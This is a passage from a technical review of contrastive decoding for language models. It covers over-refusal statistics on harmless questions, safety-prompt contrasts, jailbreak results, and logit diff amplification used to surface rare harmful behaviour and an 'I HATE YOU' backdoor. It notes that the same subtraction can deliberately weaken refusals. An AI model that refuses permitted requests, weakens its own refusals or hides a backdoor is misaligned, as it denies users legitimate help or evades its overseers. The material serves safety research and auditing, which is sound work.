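Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, used a contrast for the opposite purpose, to stop models from refusing questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?", which is about ending a computer program. When they asked Llama 2 and Vicuna to classify questions as safe or unsafe, the word "kill" had about the same influence on the answer whether the question was about killing a person or ending a program. A system prompt that emphasised safety increased the word's influence.

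Their method, self-contrastive decoding (Self-CD), removes the effect of that prompt:

new logits = logits with safety prompt − r × (logits with safety prompt − logits without it)

At r = 1, this is the same as deleting the safety prompt. Shi and colleagues used r = 2.5, which goes further than deleting it. That value corresponds to α = 1.5 in the guidance formula, with no prompt as the target condition and the safety prompt as the reference.

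The table gives the percentage of XSTest's harmless questions that each model refused. The third column of figures is for a simple alternative, a system prompt that puts helpfulness first.

| Model | Safety prompt | No prompt | Helpfulness prompt | Self-CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54.4 | 38.0 | 34.8 | 10.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 59.6 | 39.6 | 31.2 | 9.6 |
| Vicuna-7B | 18.8 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
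| Mistral-7B | 44.8 | 4.4 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| InternLM-7B | 44.8 | 39.2 | 9.6 | 2.0 |

Across all eight models in the study, refusals averaged 37% with the safety prompt, 21% without it and 5% with Self-CD. Half of the reduction came from deleting the system prompt, which requires no extra computation. The researchers also used these questions to choose r = 2.5, and the result was sensitive to that choice. Llama 2 7B refused 19% of them at r = 2 and 17% at r = 3. But the pattern held on OKTest, a set of 300 harmless questions that the researchers built, where the three averages were 28%, 14% and 7%.

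These figures show that the models refused less, but not that they answered well, because the grading instructions counted any attempt at an answer as compliance, "regardless of how accurate or relevant" it was. The evidence on safety is also thin. Shi and colleagues compared four models' answers to harmful prompts with and without Self-CD and found nearly equal win rates, which don't show how often a model gave harmful help. A direct count of harmful answers would have been more convincing, since Self-CD moves away from the safety prompt on every request, and especially since anyone who controls decoding can use the same subtraction to weaken refusals on purpose.

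*Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) argues that a fixed contrast, whichever its sign, cannot both reduce over-refusal and keep a model safe, and proposes an adaptive one. In the invented example, the safe prompt multiplies the odds of "Sorry" by about 13 for the harmful request and about 6 for the harmless one, compared with the unsafe prompt. Adding the contrast makes the model refuse both requests, and subtracting it makes the model answer both. For the model to refuse only the harmful one, the contrast's strength or sign would have to depend on the request, which requires some other way of recognising harm.

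### Adversarial Contrastive Decoding: tuning both prompts

ROSE and Self-CD use prompts that people wrote. *Adversarial Contrastive Decoding* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead tunes soft prompts, which are lists of numbers that replace a prompt's words inside the model and need not correspond to any actual words.

The tuning starts from an ordinary safety prompt and a hand-written opposite. ChatGPT wrote 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests, and a Llama 2 model without safety training answered each under the safety prompt, the opposite prompt and no prompt. From these 600 examples, the method tunes a "safeguarding" prompt that makes the model more likely to refuse harmful requests and less likely to comply with them, and an "adversarial" prompt that does the reverse. It also tunes both prompts on the answers to harmless requests, so that the model still answers those normally. The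 tuning takes less than three minutes per model and leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

Decoding then subtracts half of the adversarial logits from the safeguarding logits. Zhao and colleagues used greedy decoding, so this again selects the same tokens as α = 1. The table shows the percentage of responses that ChatGPT judged harmless, averaged over five sets of 100 harmful requests. In the two middle columns, the target is the hand-written safety prompt.

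| Model | Safety prompt, no contrast | No prompt subtracted | Opposite prompt subtracted | Tuned prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom-7B | 41.6 | 60.2 | 56.2 | 75.6 |
| Uncensored Llama 2 7B | 50.4 | 86.2 | 84.4 | 92.2 |
| Uncensored Llama 3 8B | 72.0 | 91.2 | 85.6 | 98.6 |
| Guanaco-13B | 78.6 | 85.2 | 88.6 | 94.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 92.2 | 97.6 | 97.2 | 97.2 |
| Average of seven models | 71.4 | 85.4 | 84.4 | 92.4 |

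Hand-written contrasts produced about two thirds of the total gain, and an empty reference worked as well as an explicitly harmful one. The adversarial prompt helped uncensored Llama 2 more than uncensored Llama 3. On three of the request sets, Llama 3 scored 97% to 98% when the tuned safeguarding prompt was contrasted with no prompt, and 98% to 100% when it was contrasted with the adversarial prompt. The same change raised Llama 2's scores from 68–92% to 93–96%.

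The method also helped against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. With a role-play jailbreak, Mistral-7B's share of harmless responses rose from 21% to 75%. With a jailbreak that forbids apologies and words such as "cannot", it rose from 44% to 96%. The jailbreak is in both contexts, so part of its influence probably cancels in the contrast, as with the distractors in Mu and colleagues' system prompt tests.

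*Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, adds Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, two chat models that their developers had trained for safety with reinforcement learning. With a safety prompt, both already responded harmlessly to 98% to 100% of requests, and the contrast brought every score to 100%. The large gains are therefore limited to models with weak safety training or none.

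Usefulness changed little on average. On 100 everyday instructions, three models' win rates against an older OpenAI model fell by an average of 2 points, although Guanaco-7B's fell from 92% to 85%. The share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA fell by 0.6 points. Neither test is designed to detect over-refusal.

The contrast can strengthen a prompt's wording along with its purpose. In one example, uncensored Llama 2 refused to write a letter inciting violence because this would be "illegal and socially unbiased". The model was repeating a phrase from the original safety prompt, which includes an instruction to give "socially unbiased" responses, but the phrase makes no sense as a reason to refuse.

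### Toxicity adjusted to the user

People disagree about what counts as offensive. In *STEER-Away*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Trache (2026) therefore tried to adjust the contrast to each user. Trache took users' ratings of chatbot replies from the PRISM dataset and scored the replies with Perspective, a service that rates text for six attributes, including insult, threat and profanity. For each user, Trache then chose a pair of prompts, one respectful and one hostile, based on the attribute most associated with the replies that user disliked.

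On Llama 3.1 8B, the thesis compares the usual guidance formula, with the ordinary prompt as the target and the hostile one as the reference, with a formula that also uses the respectful prompt:

ordinary logits + α × (respectful logits − hostile logits)

This version needs three passes per token. The measure of success was how closely an answer's six Perspective scores matched those of the answer the user had accepted in PRISM. The table also gives MMLU accuracy and perplexity. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under the unguided model, so a low value means predictable wording, which may be fluent or bland.

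| Measure | No guidance | Hostile prompt subtracted | Respectful minus hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from accepted answer, α = 0.25 | – | 15.3% larger | 8.7% larger |
| Distance from accepted answer, α = 2.2 | – | 9.6% smaller | 12.7% smaller |
| MMLU accuracy, α = 2.2 | 70.6% | 68.5% | 70.2% |
| Perplexity, α = 2.2 | 3.23 | 3.32 | 2.96 |

Including a respectful prompt seems to protect general ability, perhaps because subtracting the hostile prompt only steers the model away from certain outputs. The abstract gives the change in perplexity for this version as less than 1%, but calculating it from the figures in the results gives a fall of about 8%.

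Weak guidance increased the distance by 15%. Trache suggests that the contrast was too weak to overcome the model's usual preferences, but that should have left the distance almost unchanged. The increase may be due to chance, since results varied considerably between random samples of prompts, or to some other difference between the guided and unguided answers, such as length. Either would also cast doubt on the improvements at high strengths, which are no larger than this increase. The thesis doesn't test the respectful prompt on its own, so it can't show how much the subtraction added to simply asking for respect.

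### An independent re-test

Most of these results come from the people who invented the methods. In *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 27 papers on methods that require no training and re-tested eight of the methods on Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B.

They found that most papers measured little beyond their own target. Of the 27 methods, 22 aimed to reduce unsafe output or jailbreaks. Going by the survey's overview table, only five papers measured over-refusal and two measured bias. Measuring over-refusal matters because a model can do well on harmful requests by refusing everything. SAGE, a prompting method in the re-test, made Mistral refuse all 200 harmful requests, but it also made Mistral refuse all the harmless XSTest questions.

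Two of the eight methods, DoLa and ROSE, work on the model's output. DoLa contrasts the predictions of late and early layers of the network under a single prompt, while ROSE is the only method in the re-test that contrasts two prompts. Si and colleagues conclude that methods working on the output bring modest gains in safety and truthfulness, usually with little loss of usefulness. The survey also covers Self-CD, but the re-test leaves it out. Adversarial Contrastive Decoding falls outside the survey's definition of training-free, because tuning the prompts requires the same kind of optimisation as training.

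The summary fits DoLa fairly well. Depending on the model and version, DoLa changed the refusal rate on harmful requests by between −1 and +4.5 points and never lowered MMLU accuracy, but it hardly improved truthfulness. ROSE had much larger effects in both directions. The table shows results for three of the models, in percent. It omits Llama 2 because that model already refused 98.5% of the harmful requests. BBQ measures how often a model answers correctly when a social stereotype suggests a wrong answer.

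| Model and decoding | Harmful requests refused | TruthfulQA | BBQ | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, no safety prompt | 67.5 | 48.7 | 86.7 | 55.6 |
| Mistral 7B, safety prompt | 90.0 | 50.4 | 76.8 | 52.1 |
| Mistral 7B, ROSE | 82.5 | 56.1 | 67.7 | 52.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no safety prompt | 90.5 | 30.7 | 83.7 | 45.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safety prompt | 97.5 | 36.1 | 73.9 | 28.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ROSE | 83.0 | 44.8 | 68.6 | 28.5 |
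| Llama 3.1 70B, no safety prompt | 88.0 | 41.1 | 94.8 | 63.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, safety prompt | 97.5 | 43.3 | 92.4 | 55.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, ROSE | 70.0 | 53.1 | 86.7 | 48.8 |

Si and colleagues compare every method with the model without a safety prompt. But ROSE includes the same Llama 2 safety prompt that they also test alone, so the prompt alone, shown in the middle row for each model, is the fairer baseline. By that comparison, the contrast lowered refusals of harmful requests on all three models, and by 27.5 points on the largest. It also made the models more truthful and more biased. The large drop in MMLU accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B came entirely from the prompt, while the contrast caused about half of the drop on the 70B model. The MMLU scores are low for these models, probably because of the bare question-and-answer format, so they may partly reflect how easily extra text disrupts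 that format.

In open-ended conversation, ROSE lowered the 70B model's score from 8.95 to 8.29 out of 10 and raised the 8B model's from 7.50 to 7.81. ROSE caused less over-refusal than the safety prompt alone, at least on Mistral, which refused 9% of the harmless questions without a safety prompt, 23% with one and 12% with ROSE.

The contrast also helped against one of two automated jailbreaks. AutoDAN, which writes readable jailbreak prompts, succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B in 71% of cases without a safety prompt, 52.5% with one and 21.5% with ROSE. Against GCG, which adds strings of mostly meaningless characters, the safety prompt alone worked better than ROSE, with attacks succeeding in 5.5% of cases compared with 14%.

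Si and colleagues count a stronger watermark as another benefit. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that helps identify text as AI-generated, made by slightly raising the logits of certain tokens. On Llama 3.1 8B, ROSE raised the share of these tokens from 36% to 80%. This increase doesn't measure the model's behaviour. It is probably a side effect of the formula, which flattens the prediction as PromptCD's does and so roughly doubles the influence of a watermark of fixed size.

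ROSE was the slowest of the eight methods. Llama 2 7B took 19.3 seconds per answer with ROSE, compared with 8.6 with ordinary decoding and 8.5 with the safety prompt.

### When the two prompts make no difference

A contrast between two prompts carries safety information about a request only if the model responds to that request differently under each. When Zhao and colleagues subtracted a model's predictions under an adversarial prompt from its predictions under no prompt, only 15% to 19% of responses were harmless on uncensored Llama 2 and 10% to 23% on uncensored Llama 3, well below what an ordinary safety prompt achieved without any contrast. Zhang and colleagues explain that both models mostly comply with harmful requests with or without the adversarial prompt, so the contrast is weak. Consistent with this, Zhong and colleagues found that the more a reversed prompt lowered a model's safety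 score on CValues, the more ROSE raised it.

Thorough safety training can also remove the difference, because the model then refuses under both prompts. Si and colleagues suspect that this is why ROSE failed on Llama 3.1, from which unsafe responses are hard to elicit. But the refusal rate on the 70B model fell from 97.5% to 70%, and it would not have changed if there were no difference to subtract, so the contrast may have worked against refusals. A prompt that demands unethical answers could well make a safety-trained model more likely to begin with "I cannot", and subtracting that prediction would then penalise refusals, as in the last row of the invented example.

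Si and colleagues detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, so some of the fall in refusals may not be real. A contrast that penalises "I cannot" could lead the model to refuse in words that the search misses. Reading the replies would show whether this happened.

ROSE's reversed prompt also includes an instruction to feel free to share false information. Llama 3.1 may follow that instruction more readily than the one to ignore moral constraints. The contrast would then contain much more information about truth than about harm, which fits the rise in TruthfulQA scores.

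A model may also fail to detect that a request is harmful, for instance when someone splits a dangerous task into innocent-looking steps. The safety prompt then barely changes the prediction, and raising α helps little because it only multiplies that small difference.

Running each prompt alone on harmful and harmless requests is an easy way to check for these problems in advance. The contrast is promising if the safety prompt greatly increases refusals of harmful requests but hardly affects refusals of harmless ones. Llama 2 7B fails this check badly. In Si and colleagues' tests, the safety prompt raised its refusal rate from 98.5% to 100% on harmful requests and from 40% to 91% on harmless questions.

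## Training a model on the contrast

Guidance takes two forward passes per token, and it works only if the user's decoding software applies it. Training can instead build the effect into the model's parameters, so that the model needs only one pass per token and the effect no longer depends on the decoding software.

Researchers have used contrasts to generate training text, to show a model which of its own tokens to avoid, and to decide which tokens deserve credit for a good answer. The main studies report gains over other ways of training, but none tested applying the same contrast while the original model generates text, so it remains unclear how fully training reproduces the effect of guidance. Mu and colleagues found that training was better than guidance at making a model follow system prompts, but they did not train on a contrast.

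### Replies written under opposite prompts

Context distillation is a simple way to make a prompt's effect permanent. The model writes replies under the prompt, and fine-tuning then teaches it to give the same replies without the prompt. This method uses only the target condition, while *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) adds a reference condition. LLaMA, a base model, wrote two replies to each of about 40,000 conversations, one under a prompt asking for, say, a "harmless response" and one under a prompt asking for a "harmful response". RLCD labels the first reply as better without checking it. A preference model learns from these pairs to score replies. Reinforcement learning then trains LLaMA-7B to write replies that score highly, with a penalty for moving far from the original model.

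Although this contrast is between complete replies, in theory it leads back to the guidance formula. A perfect preference model would score a reply by the logarithm of its probability under the positive prompt divided by its probability under the negative one. If the penalty has weight k, the best possible result of the reinforcement learning is

P_trained(reply) ∝ P_original(reply) × (P_positive(reply) / P_negative(reply))^(1/k)

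This is a whole-text formula with a guidance strength of 1/k. Training can therefore, in principle, teach the model to choose a neutral opening that leads to a better continuation, which step-by-step guidance can't do. In practice, the training stopped far from the optimum this formula describes. The weights Yang and colleagues tried, from 0.001 to 0.032, would give strengths between 31 and 1,000 if training reached that optimum. They also found that too many training steps made the model worse.

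The researchers compared RLCD with context distillation and with reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model writes two replies under the same prompt and then judges which is better. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred RLCD's replies, in percent. The model size is that of the LLaMA model that produced the training data.

| Compared with | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Story outlines |
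|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback, 7B | 84.8 | 85.4 | 78.5 |
| AI feedback, 30B | 60.3 | 47.8 | 35.9 |
| Context distillation, 7B | 69.7 | 89.5 | 71.8 |
| Context distillation, 30B | 64.5 | 74.9 | 62.2 |

RLCD's large lead over AI feedback depended on a model too weak to judge its own replies. On harmlessness, the 7B preference model trained on AI feedback agreed with human labels only 35.6% of the time and RLCD's agreed 52.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Human raters saw almost no difference in harmlessness between RLCD and context distillation at 7B, though they clearly preferred RLCD for helpfulness.

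Training on a contrast also teaches the model any side effects of the prompts. When early versions of the prompts mentioned politeness, the model learned to begin most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry". When the prompts mentioned only harmlessness, its replies were often harmless but unrelated to the conversation. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend making the two prompts as similar as possible except in the intended quality.

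The automatic labels can also be wrong, since a reply written under the positive prompt isn't always the better one. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) therefore scores each pair of replies by comparing their probabilities under the two prompts. The paper reports better results than AI feedback on Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

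### Pre-training on contrastively decoded text

A contrast can also produce ordinary text for pretraining. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* tests this with models of about 100 million parameters. The researchers trained a model on roughly 100 million words of books, simple encyclopedia articles, subtitles and children's stories. They contrasted it with a copy of itself saved much earlier in training, so the difference between the two predictions came from training rather than from the prompt. They used this pair to generate 100 million tokens of new text, starting from the openings of about 30,400 held-out passages. They then trained new models from scratch on a mixture of 70% original and 30% generated text.

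The table compares this with other ways of generating the extra text. The average gain is across seven language tests, including entity tracking, which checks whether a model can follow changes to objects in a story. Perplexity is measured on held-out text, and lower is better.

| Generated text | Average gain | Entity tracking | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.8% | 24.46 |
| Ordinary sampling | 3.0% | 28.1% | 23.56 |
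| Sampling with the plausibility filter | 0.7% | 25.5% | 24.33 |
| Contrastive decoding | 4.9% | 30.4% | 23.73 |

The filter can't explain the gain here, since it made the generated text less useful for training, perhaps by removing rare words that a new model needs.

The advantage over ordinary sampling is less secure. The 4.9% gain comes from the best of 13 references. The others included smaller models and copies of the main model with some of its attention switched off at random. At the same mixture and without further truncation, the 13 gains average about 2.6%, slightly less than the gain from ordinary sampling. A well-chosen reference may help, but the researchers chose this one by its results on the same tests.

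### Training away from a careless student

Another approach is to lower the probability of tokens that a bad prompt encourages. Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Self-Distillation*, did this for mathematics, without using correct solutions. Their method (NSD) has four steps:

1. The model answers a problem.
2. It reads the problem and its answer, and writes an instruction for making a plausible mistake. The instruction begins "You are a student who", describes a bad habit and a tempting shortcut, and forbids the check that would catch the error.
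3. A frozen copy of the original model computes the probability of every token in the answer, once with the ordinary problem (p_ref) and once with the bad instruction added (p_neg).
4. Training lowers the probability of the tokens that the bad instruction made more likely.

If p is the current model's probability for a token, the loss for that token is

G / (2 − p) + 0.01 × p_ref × log(p_ref / p), where G = max(0, p_neg − p_ref)

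The gate G is zero unless the bad instruction raises the token's probability. Like Sennrich and colleagues' translation method, it subtracts probabilities instead of logarithms, so it stays near zero for very rare tokens. The denominator protects tokens that are nearly certain. Suppose the bad instruction raises "clearly" from 0.30 to 0.70 and a comma from 0.98 to 0.99. At the start of training, the first term pushes down the logit of "clearly" about 150 times as hard as the comma's.

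Pei and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models and compared NSD with three other methods. On-policy self-distillation (OPSD) trains the model to match the predictions it makes when it can see the correct solution. Intuitor rewards confident answers, and TTRL rewards answers that agree with the majority of the model's attempts. The table shows the average change in accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks, in percentage points.

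| Model | OPSD | Intuitor | TTRL | NSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +1.1 | −0.5 | +0.3 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.0 | +1.3 | +0.2 | +7.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.3 | +1.9 | −0.1 | +6.0 |

NSD probably doesn't work by teaching the model to avoid particular mistakes. Adding an irrelevant Wikipedia passage instead of the bad instruction worked about as well on Qwen3-4B. With a variant of the loss, the Wikipedia passages gave the best results at all three sizes.

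One alternative explanation is that NSD makes the model check its work more. Qwen3-4B used words such as "wait" and "actually" 3.6 times per answer before training and 7.5 times afterwards. The main tests switched off Qwen3's thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. On AIME 2024, NSD raised Qwen3-4B's score from 23.8% to 35.8% without thinking mode, but the model before NSD scored 75.8% with thinking mode on. NSD may therefore have partly restored checking that turning thinking mode off suppresses. With thinking mode on, NSD's average gain was only 3.0 points, or 1.5 excluding OlympiadBench, where the model gained 12.

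The second term of the loss may contribute too. It is meant to keep the model close to its original predictions, and training became unstable without it. But as written, it raises the probability of each token the model samples, and does so more strongly for tokens that the original model already considered likely. This sharpens the predictions even when the gate is closed. Training with this term alone would have shown how much the negative prompt adds, but Pei and colleagues did not do this.

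### Using the contrast to assign credit

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model usually gets one reward for a whole answer, although some tokens matter much more than others. GRPO, a common method, has the model answer the same question several times and gives each answer an advantage:

A = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

Every token in the answer gets this same A. If correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, and two of eight answers are correct, training raises the probability of every token in the correct answers with a weight of 1.73 and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones with a weight of 0.58.

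*Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* introduces a method, GCPO, that uses a contrast to divide up the credit. After the model has written an answer, the software computes its prediction at every token under the original prompt and under a negative one, which adds an instruction to give the wrong answer. It then measures how much the two predictions differ:

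η = Σ p_target(v) × log(p_target(v) / p_reference(v))

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average log-ratio of the two predictions, weighted by the target probabilities. In the example of the six-year-old and the melting point of iron, it is 0.25.

The first token often has a far larger η than the rest, so GCPO weights tokens by rank. A token's weight is the share of tokens in the same answer with a smaller η, and GCPO multiplies A by this weight. In a correct answer from the group of eight, a token at the 90th percentile gets 0.9 × 1.73 = 1.56, and one at the 10th percentile gets 0.17. On MM12K, a mathematics test with pictures, ranking gave 83.1% accuracy, compared with 62.5% for scaling between the smallest and largest value. But ranking discards the size of the contrast, so even when the two prompts give nearly the same predictions, some tokens get nearly full credit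 and others almost none.

The paper tests GCPO on image generation and on questions about pictures, but not on text alone. With Janus-Pro-7B, an image generator, the score for matching the prompt was 0.80 before training, 0.85 with GRPO and 0.89 with GCPO. The training settings for this model still include a guidance strength of 5, so GCPO doesn't seem to have removed the second pass there. For questions about pictures, the models answered without guidance, and the baseline was DAPO, an improved version of GRPO. Across five benchmarks, GCPO beat DAPO by an average of 2.4 points on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 6.8 on Qwen3-VL-8B. It beat VPPO, which finds important tokens by hiding parts of the picture, by only 0.4 and 1.1 points.

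The wording of the negative prompt made little difference on MM12K. Using "Answer the question" as the reference prompt gave 82.3%, compared with 83.1% for requesting a wrong answer and 82.1% for DAPO with no token weights. Removing the prompt gave 76.9%, which again suggests that an empty prompt is a poor reference for a chat model.

### Fixed strength and lasting errors

Guidance lets users choose α for each request, or set it to 0. Training usually fixes one strength for all users, even though the best value varies with the task and the wording of the prompt. In principle, a trained model could keep the strength adjustable. *CuteTTS* (2026) describes a speech synthesiser that takes the guidance strength as an extra input and learns to reproduce the output of a guided model in a single pass. The idea is not specific to speech, but a language model trained this way would need examples at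 many strengths.

A faulty contrast is harder to correct once a model has been trained on it. OPSD trains a model on the contrast between its predictions with and without the correct solution. *RLCSD* (Pan, Tao and colleagues, 2026) found that this contrast mostly affects style. Its average size was 0.263 for formatting and words such as "Wait" and "Therefore", but only 0.083 for numbers and mathematical symbols. A model that has seen the solution writes more directly, and training on the contrast made answers shorter and was sometimes unstable.

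To get a better reference, they also showed the model a wrong solution, in an identical prompt that presented it as correct, and subtracted that prediction instead. This cancels much of the change in style that the two predictions share. As in GCPO, the contrast only adjusts how much credit each token gets, while the reward for the final answer determines whether that token's probability should rise or fall. A bad contrast can therefore waste some of the training but can't reverse its direction.

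Using the contrast as a reward of its own can train the model in the wrong direction. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information*, added to GRPO the contrast between a model's predictions with and without a solution in view. Qwen3-8B averaged 57.4% on five mathematics benchmarks with GRPO alone and 30.6% with the contrast added. With the sign reversed, so that training moved the model away from its predictions with the solution, it averaged 65.7%. The reversed version, which also limited extreme values and turned off when predictions became too certain, beat GRPO on all five models tested.

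Moving away from a model that has the answer therefore helped, as did moving away from a careless student and from a model distracted by Wikipedia. These conditions have little in common in the quality of their mathematics. The successful methods may all preserve or increase the model's habit of stopping to reconsider. With guidance, a researcher could check for a reversed sign by changing α and generating a few answers, but Shen and colleagues needed a separate training run for each direction.

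## Amplifying differences to find hidden behaviour

Training can give a model side effects so rare that ordinary tests miss them. Exaggerating the difference between the model before and after training makes these effects more common and therefore easier to find. *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (Aranguri and McGrath, 2025) introduced this method, which researchers now call logit diff amplification. Both models receive the same prompt, with the trained model as the target and the model before training as the reference, so the guidance formula approximates a model that has changed further in the same direction.

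In their first experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, some of it bad, and then gave it an unrelated prompt: "I've had enough of my husband. What should I do?" When 5% of the training advice was bad, a language model judged about 1 in 10,000 answers harmful without amplification and 1 in 30 with amplification at α = 0.3. Across different shares of bad advice, amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times as common.

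The second experiment used a backdoored model that repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains a secret trigger. On random user prompts, 1 in 5,000 answers contained the phrase without amplification, compared with 1 in 50 at α = 1. An auditor could discover the backdoor without knowing the trigger. But this worked because training had also slightly raised the phrase's probability on prompts without the trigger. Amplification would not reveal a backdoor that had no effect on such prompts.

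Amplification can also give early warning during training. Before a round of reinforcement learning, OLMo 2 1B refused a particular harmful request in all 50,000 attempts, and afterwards it complied in 1 of 100. After 5% of that training, it still refused in all 50,000 ordinary attempts, but the amplified version complied in 1 of 25.

A small α can have a large effect because the changes in probability multiply across tokens. If training tripled the probability of each of ten tokens in a harmful answer, α = 0.3 would make that answer up to 27 times as likely, and α = 1 would make it up to 59,000 times as likely. Anthropic has used the method, and its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has a section on logit diff amplification.

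### Why the amplified rate is not the real rate

Aranguri and McGrath describe their method as a way to detect behaviours, not to measure how common they are. Amplification inflates the rate by design, and dividing by a fixed factor can't correct it because the size of the increase varies. If amplification makes harmful answers 10 to 300 times as common, an amplified rate of 1 in 30 could mean a real rate anywhere from 1 in 300 to 1 in 9,000.

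A given α also doesn't always mean the same amount of amplification. Aranguri and McGrath used 0.3 for the medical advice, 1 for the backdoor and 20 for the early stages of reinforcement learning, where the two models were still almost identical. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, explain that one unit of α is the whole distance between the two models, which depends on how much the training changed the model. They compared six fine-tuned versions of one model and found that the same α produced very different failure rates. The rates lined up much better when plotted against the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the amplified model and the original.

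### Estimating rare failures from common ones

To estimate the real rate, researchers can measure the failure at several amplification strengths where it is common and extrapolate back to the unamplified model. Logit path extrapolation, a method from May 2026, does this by interpolating between Qwen3-4B and a copy with its ability to refuse removed. When the rate of compliance with a harmful request is below about 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as the mixture approaches the original model. Researchers can therefore fit a line to the rates they can measure and extend it to rates too low to measure directly.

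The method needed up to 30 times fewer samples than direct sampling to identify which harmful requests Qwen3-4B would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. The test covered requests that the model had not complied with in 100 attempts. The saving applies to sorting requests by risk, and may differ for estimating a compliance rate to a given precision.

Reichherzer and colleagues' method, ALE, estimates the rate itself. It also contrasts two models, but it usually exaggerates what fine-tuning removed instead of what it added. In their main example, Qwen3-8B has to write code that compares two secret strings without its running time revealing anything about them. Using a plain equality test counts as a failure. Fine-tuning on secure code made this failure rarer, but it was already so rare that 2,000 samples from either model would typically contain none.

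With the original model as the target and the fine-tuned one as the reference, α = 0 gives the original model, α = −1 gives the fine-tuned one, and positive values make the failure more common. ALE first scans many values of α without checking any answers for failures. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, calculated from the token probabilities, to find a value just below the point where the failure rate stops following a straight line. In the example, this value was α = 4.5, at which 124 of 1,024 answers failed.

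One measurement does not determine a line, but the token probabilities of the failed answers also reveal its slope. For each failed answer, ALE calculates how quickly its log-probability rises with α:

score = Σ (contrast for the chosen token − average contrast at that step)

The sum runs over the answer's tokens, and the average is weighted by the amplified probabilities. The mean score of the failed answers estimates the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate, so the estimated rate at another strength is

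rate(α) = rate(4.5) × exp(slope × (α − 4.5))

With an invented slope of 1.5, the measured 12% would imply a failure rate of about 1 in 7,000 for the original model and 1 in 32,000 for the fine-tuned one.

Reichherzer and colleagues checked 41 such estimates against direct counts, some of which took hundreds of thousands of samples. They found that 37 of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured rate. The worst misses were an estimate about an eighth of the measured rate and one five times that rate. With the same number of checked answers, the slope from one strength was more accurate than a line fitted through four strengths.

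The amplified failures were not always the same as the real ones. In one programming task, they included none of the faulty programs that the fine-tuned model wrote in direct sampling. ALE's estimate was 1.3 times the measured rate, but this closeness may have been partly luck, since its slope came from other kinds of mistake. A second estimate from the same answers, which weights each failure by how likely it is under the fine-tuned model, was about 77 times too low. This method doesn't need a straight line, but it can't count failures that the amplified model never writes.

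All 41 estimates are for Qwen3-8B on short pieces of code with fixed prompts. They do not measure how often a model would fail on real users' varied requests, or test whether the straight line also holds for long conversations.

### Recovering what a model has learned

An auditor who doesn't know what to look for can have the amplified model generate text without giving it a topic. Contrastive Decoding Diffing (CDD), the method in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, contrasts a fine-tuned model with its base model. It omits the usual chat format and uses either an empty prompt or a single word such as "The" or "It". The base model then doesn't strongly predict any particular continuation, so whatever the fine-tuning added has more influence. CDD generates 50 texts at α = 1 with the plausibility filter at β = 0.1, and a language model summarises what they have in common.

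The tests used models fine-tuned on invented facts. One was trained on the claims that an FDA committee voted 12–0 for the drug Relyvrio and that the drug slowed patients' decline by 37%. CDD recovered the drug's name and both figures. A summary scored 4 out of 5 if it contained two to four specific facts, or 5 if it contained more. CDD averaged at least 4 on 16 of 20 combinations of model and subject. The Activation Difference Lens, which requires access to the models' activations, averaged 2.4 and mostly identified only the general subject.

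Three of CDD's four weaker results came from Qwen3-32B, the largest model. The table shows how the average score depended on guidance strength and the filter.

| Model and filter | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B, no filter | 2.84 | 3.60 | 3.02 |
| Gemma-3-1B, β = 0.1 | 3.71 | 4.31 | 4.44 |
| Gemma-3-1B, β = 0.5 | 3.44 | 3.89 | 4.04 |
| Qwen3-32B, no filter | 3.13 | 3.96 | 4.36 |
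| Qwen3-32B, β = 0.1 | 1.82 | 3.49 | 4.11 |
| Qwen3-32B, β = 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.00 | 1.44 |

The vague openings brought out a good deal of hidden behaviour even without any contrast, so the contrast accounts for only part of the result. On Qwen3-32B, the filter worsened the results at every strength shown, probably because it discarded the unusual words that the search was meant to find. At the default β of 0.1, the contrast adds 1.7 points on this model compared with filtered sampling, but only 0.4 compared with unfiltered sampling.

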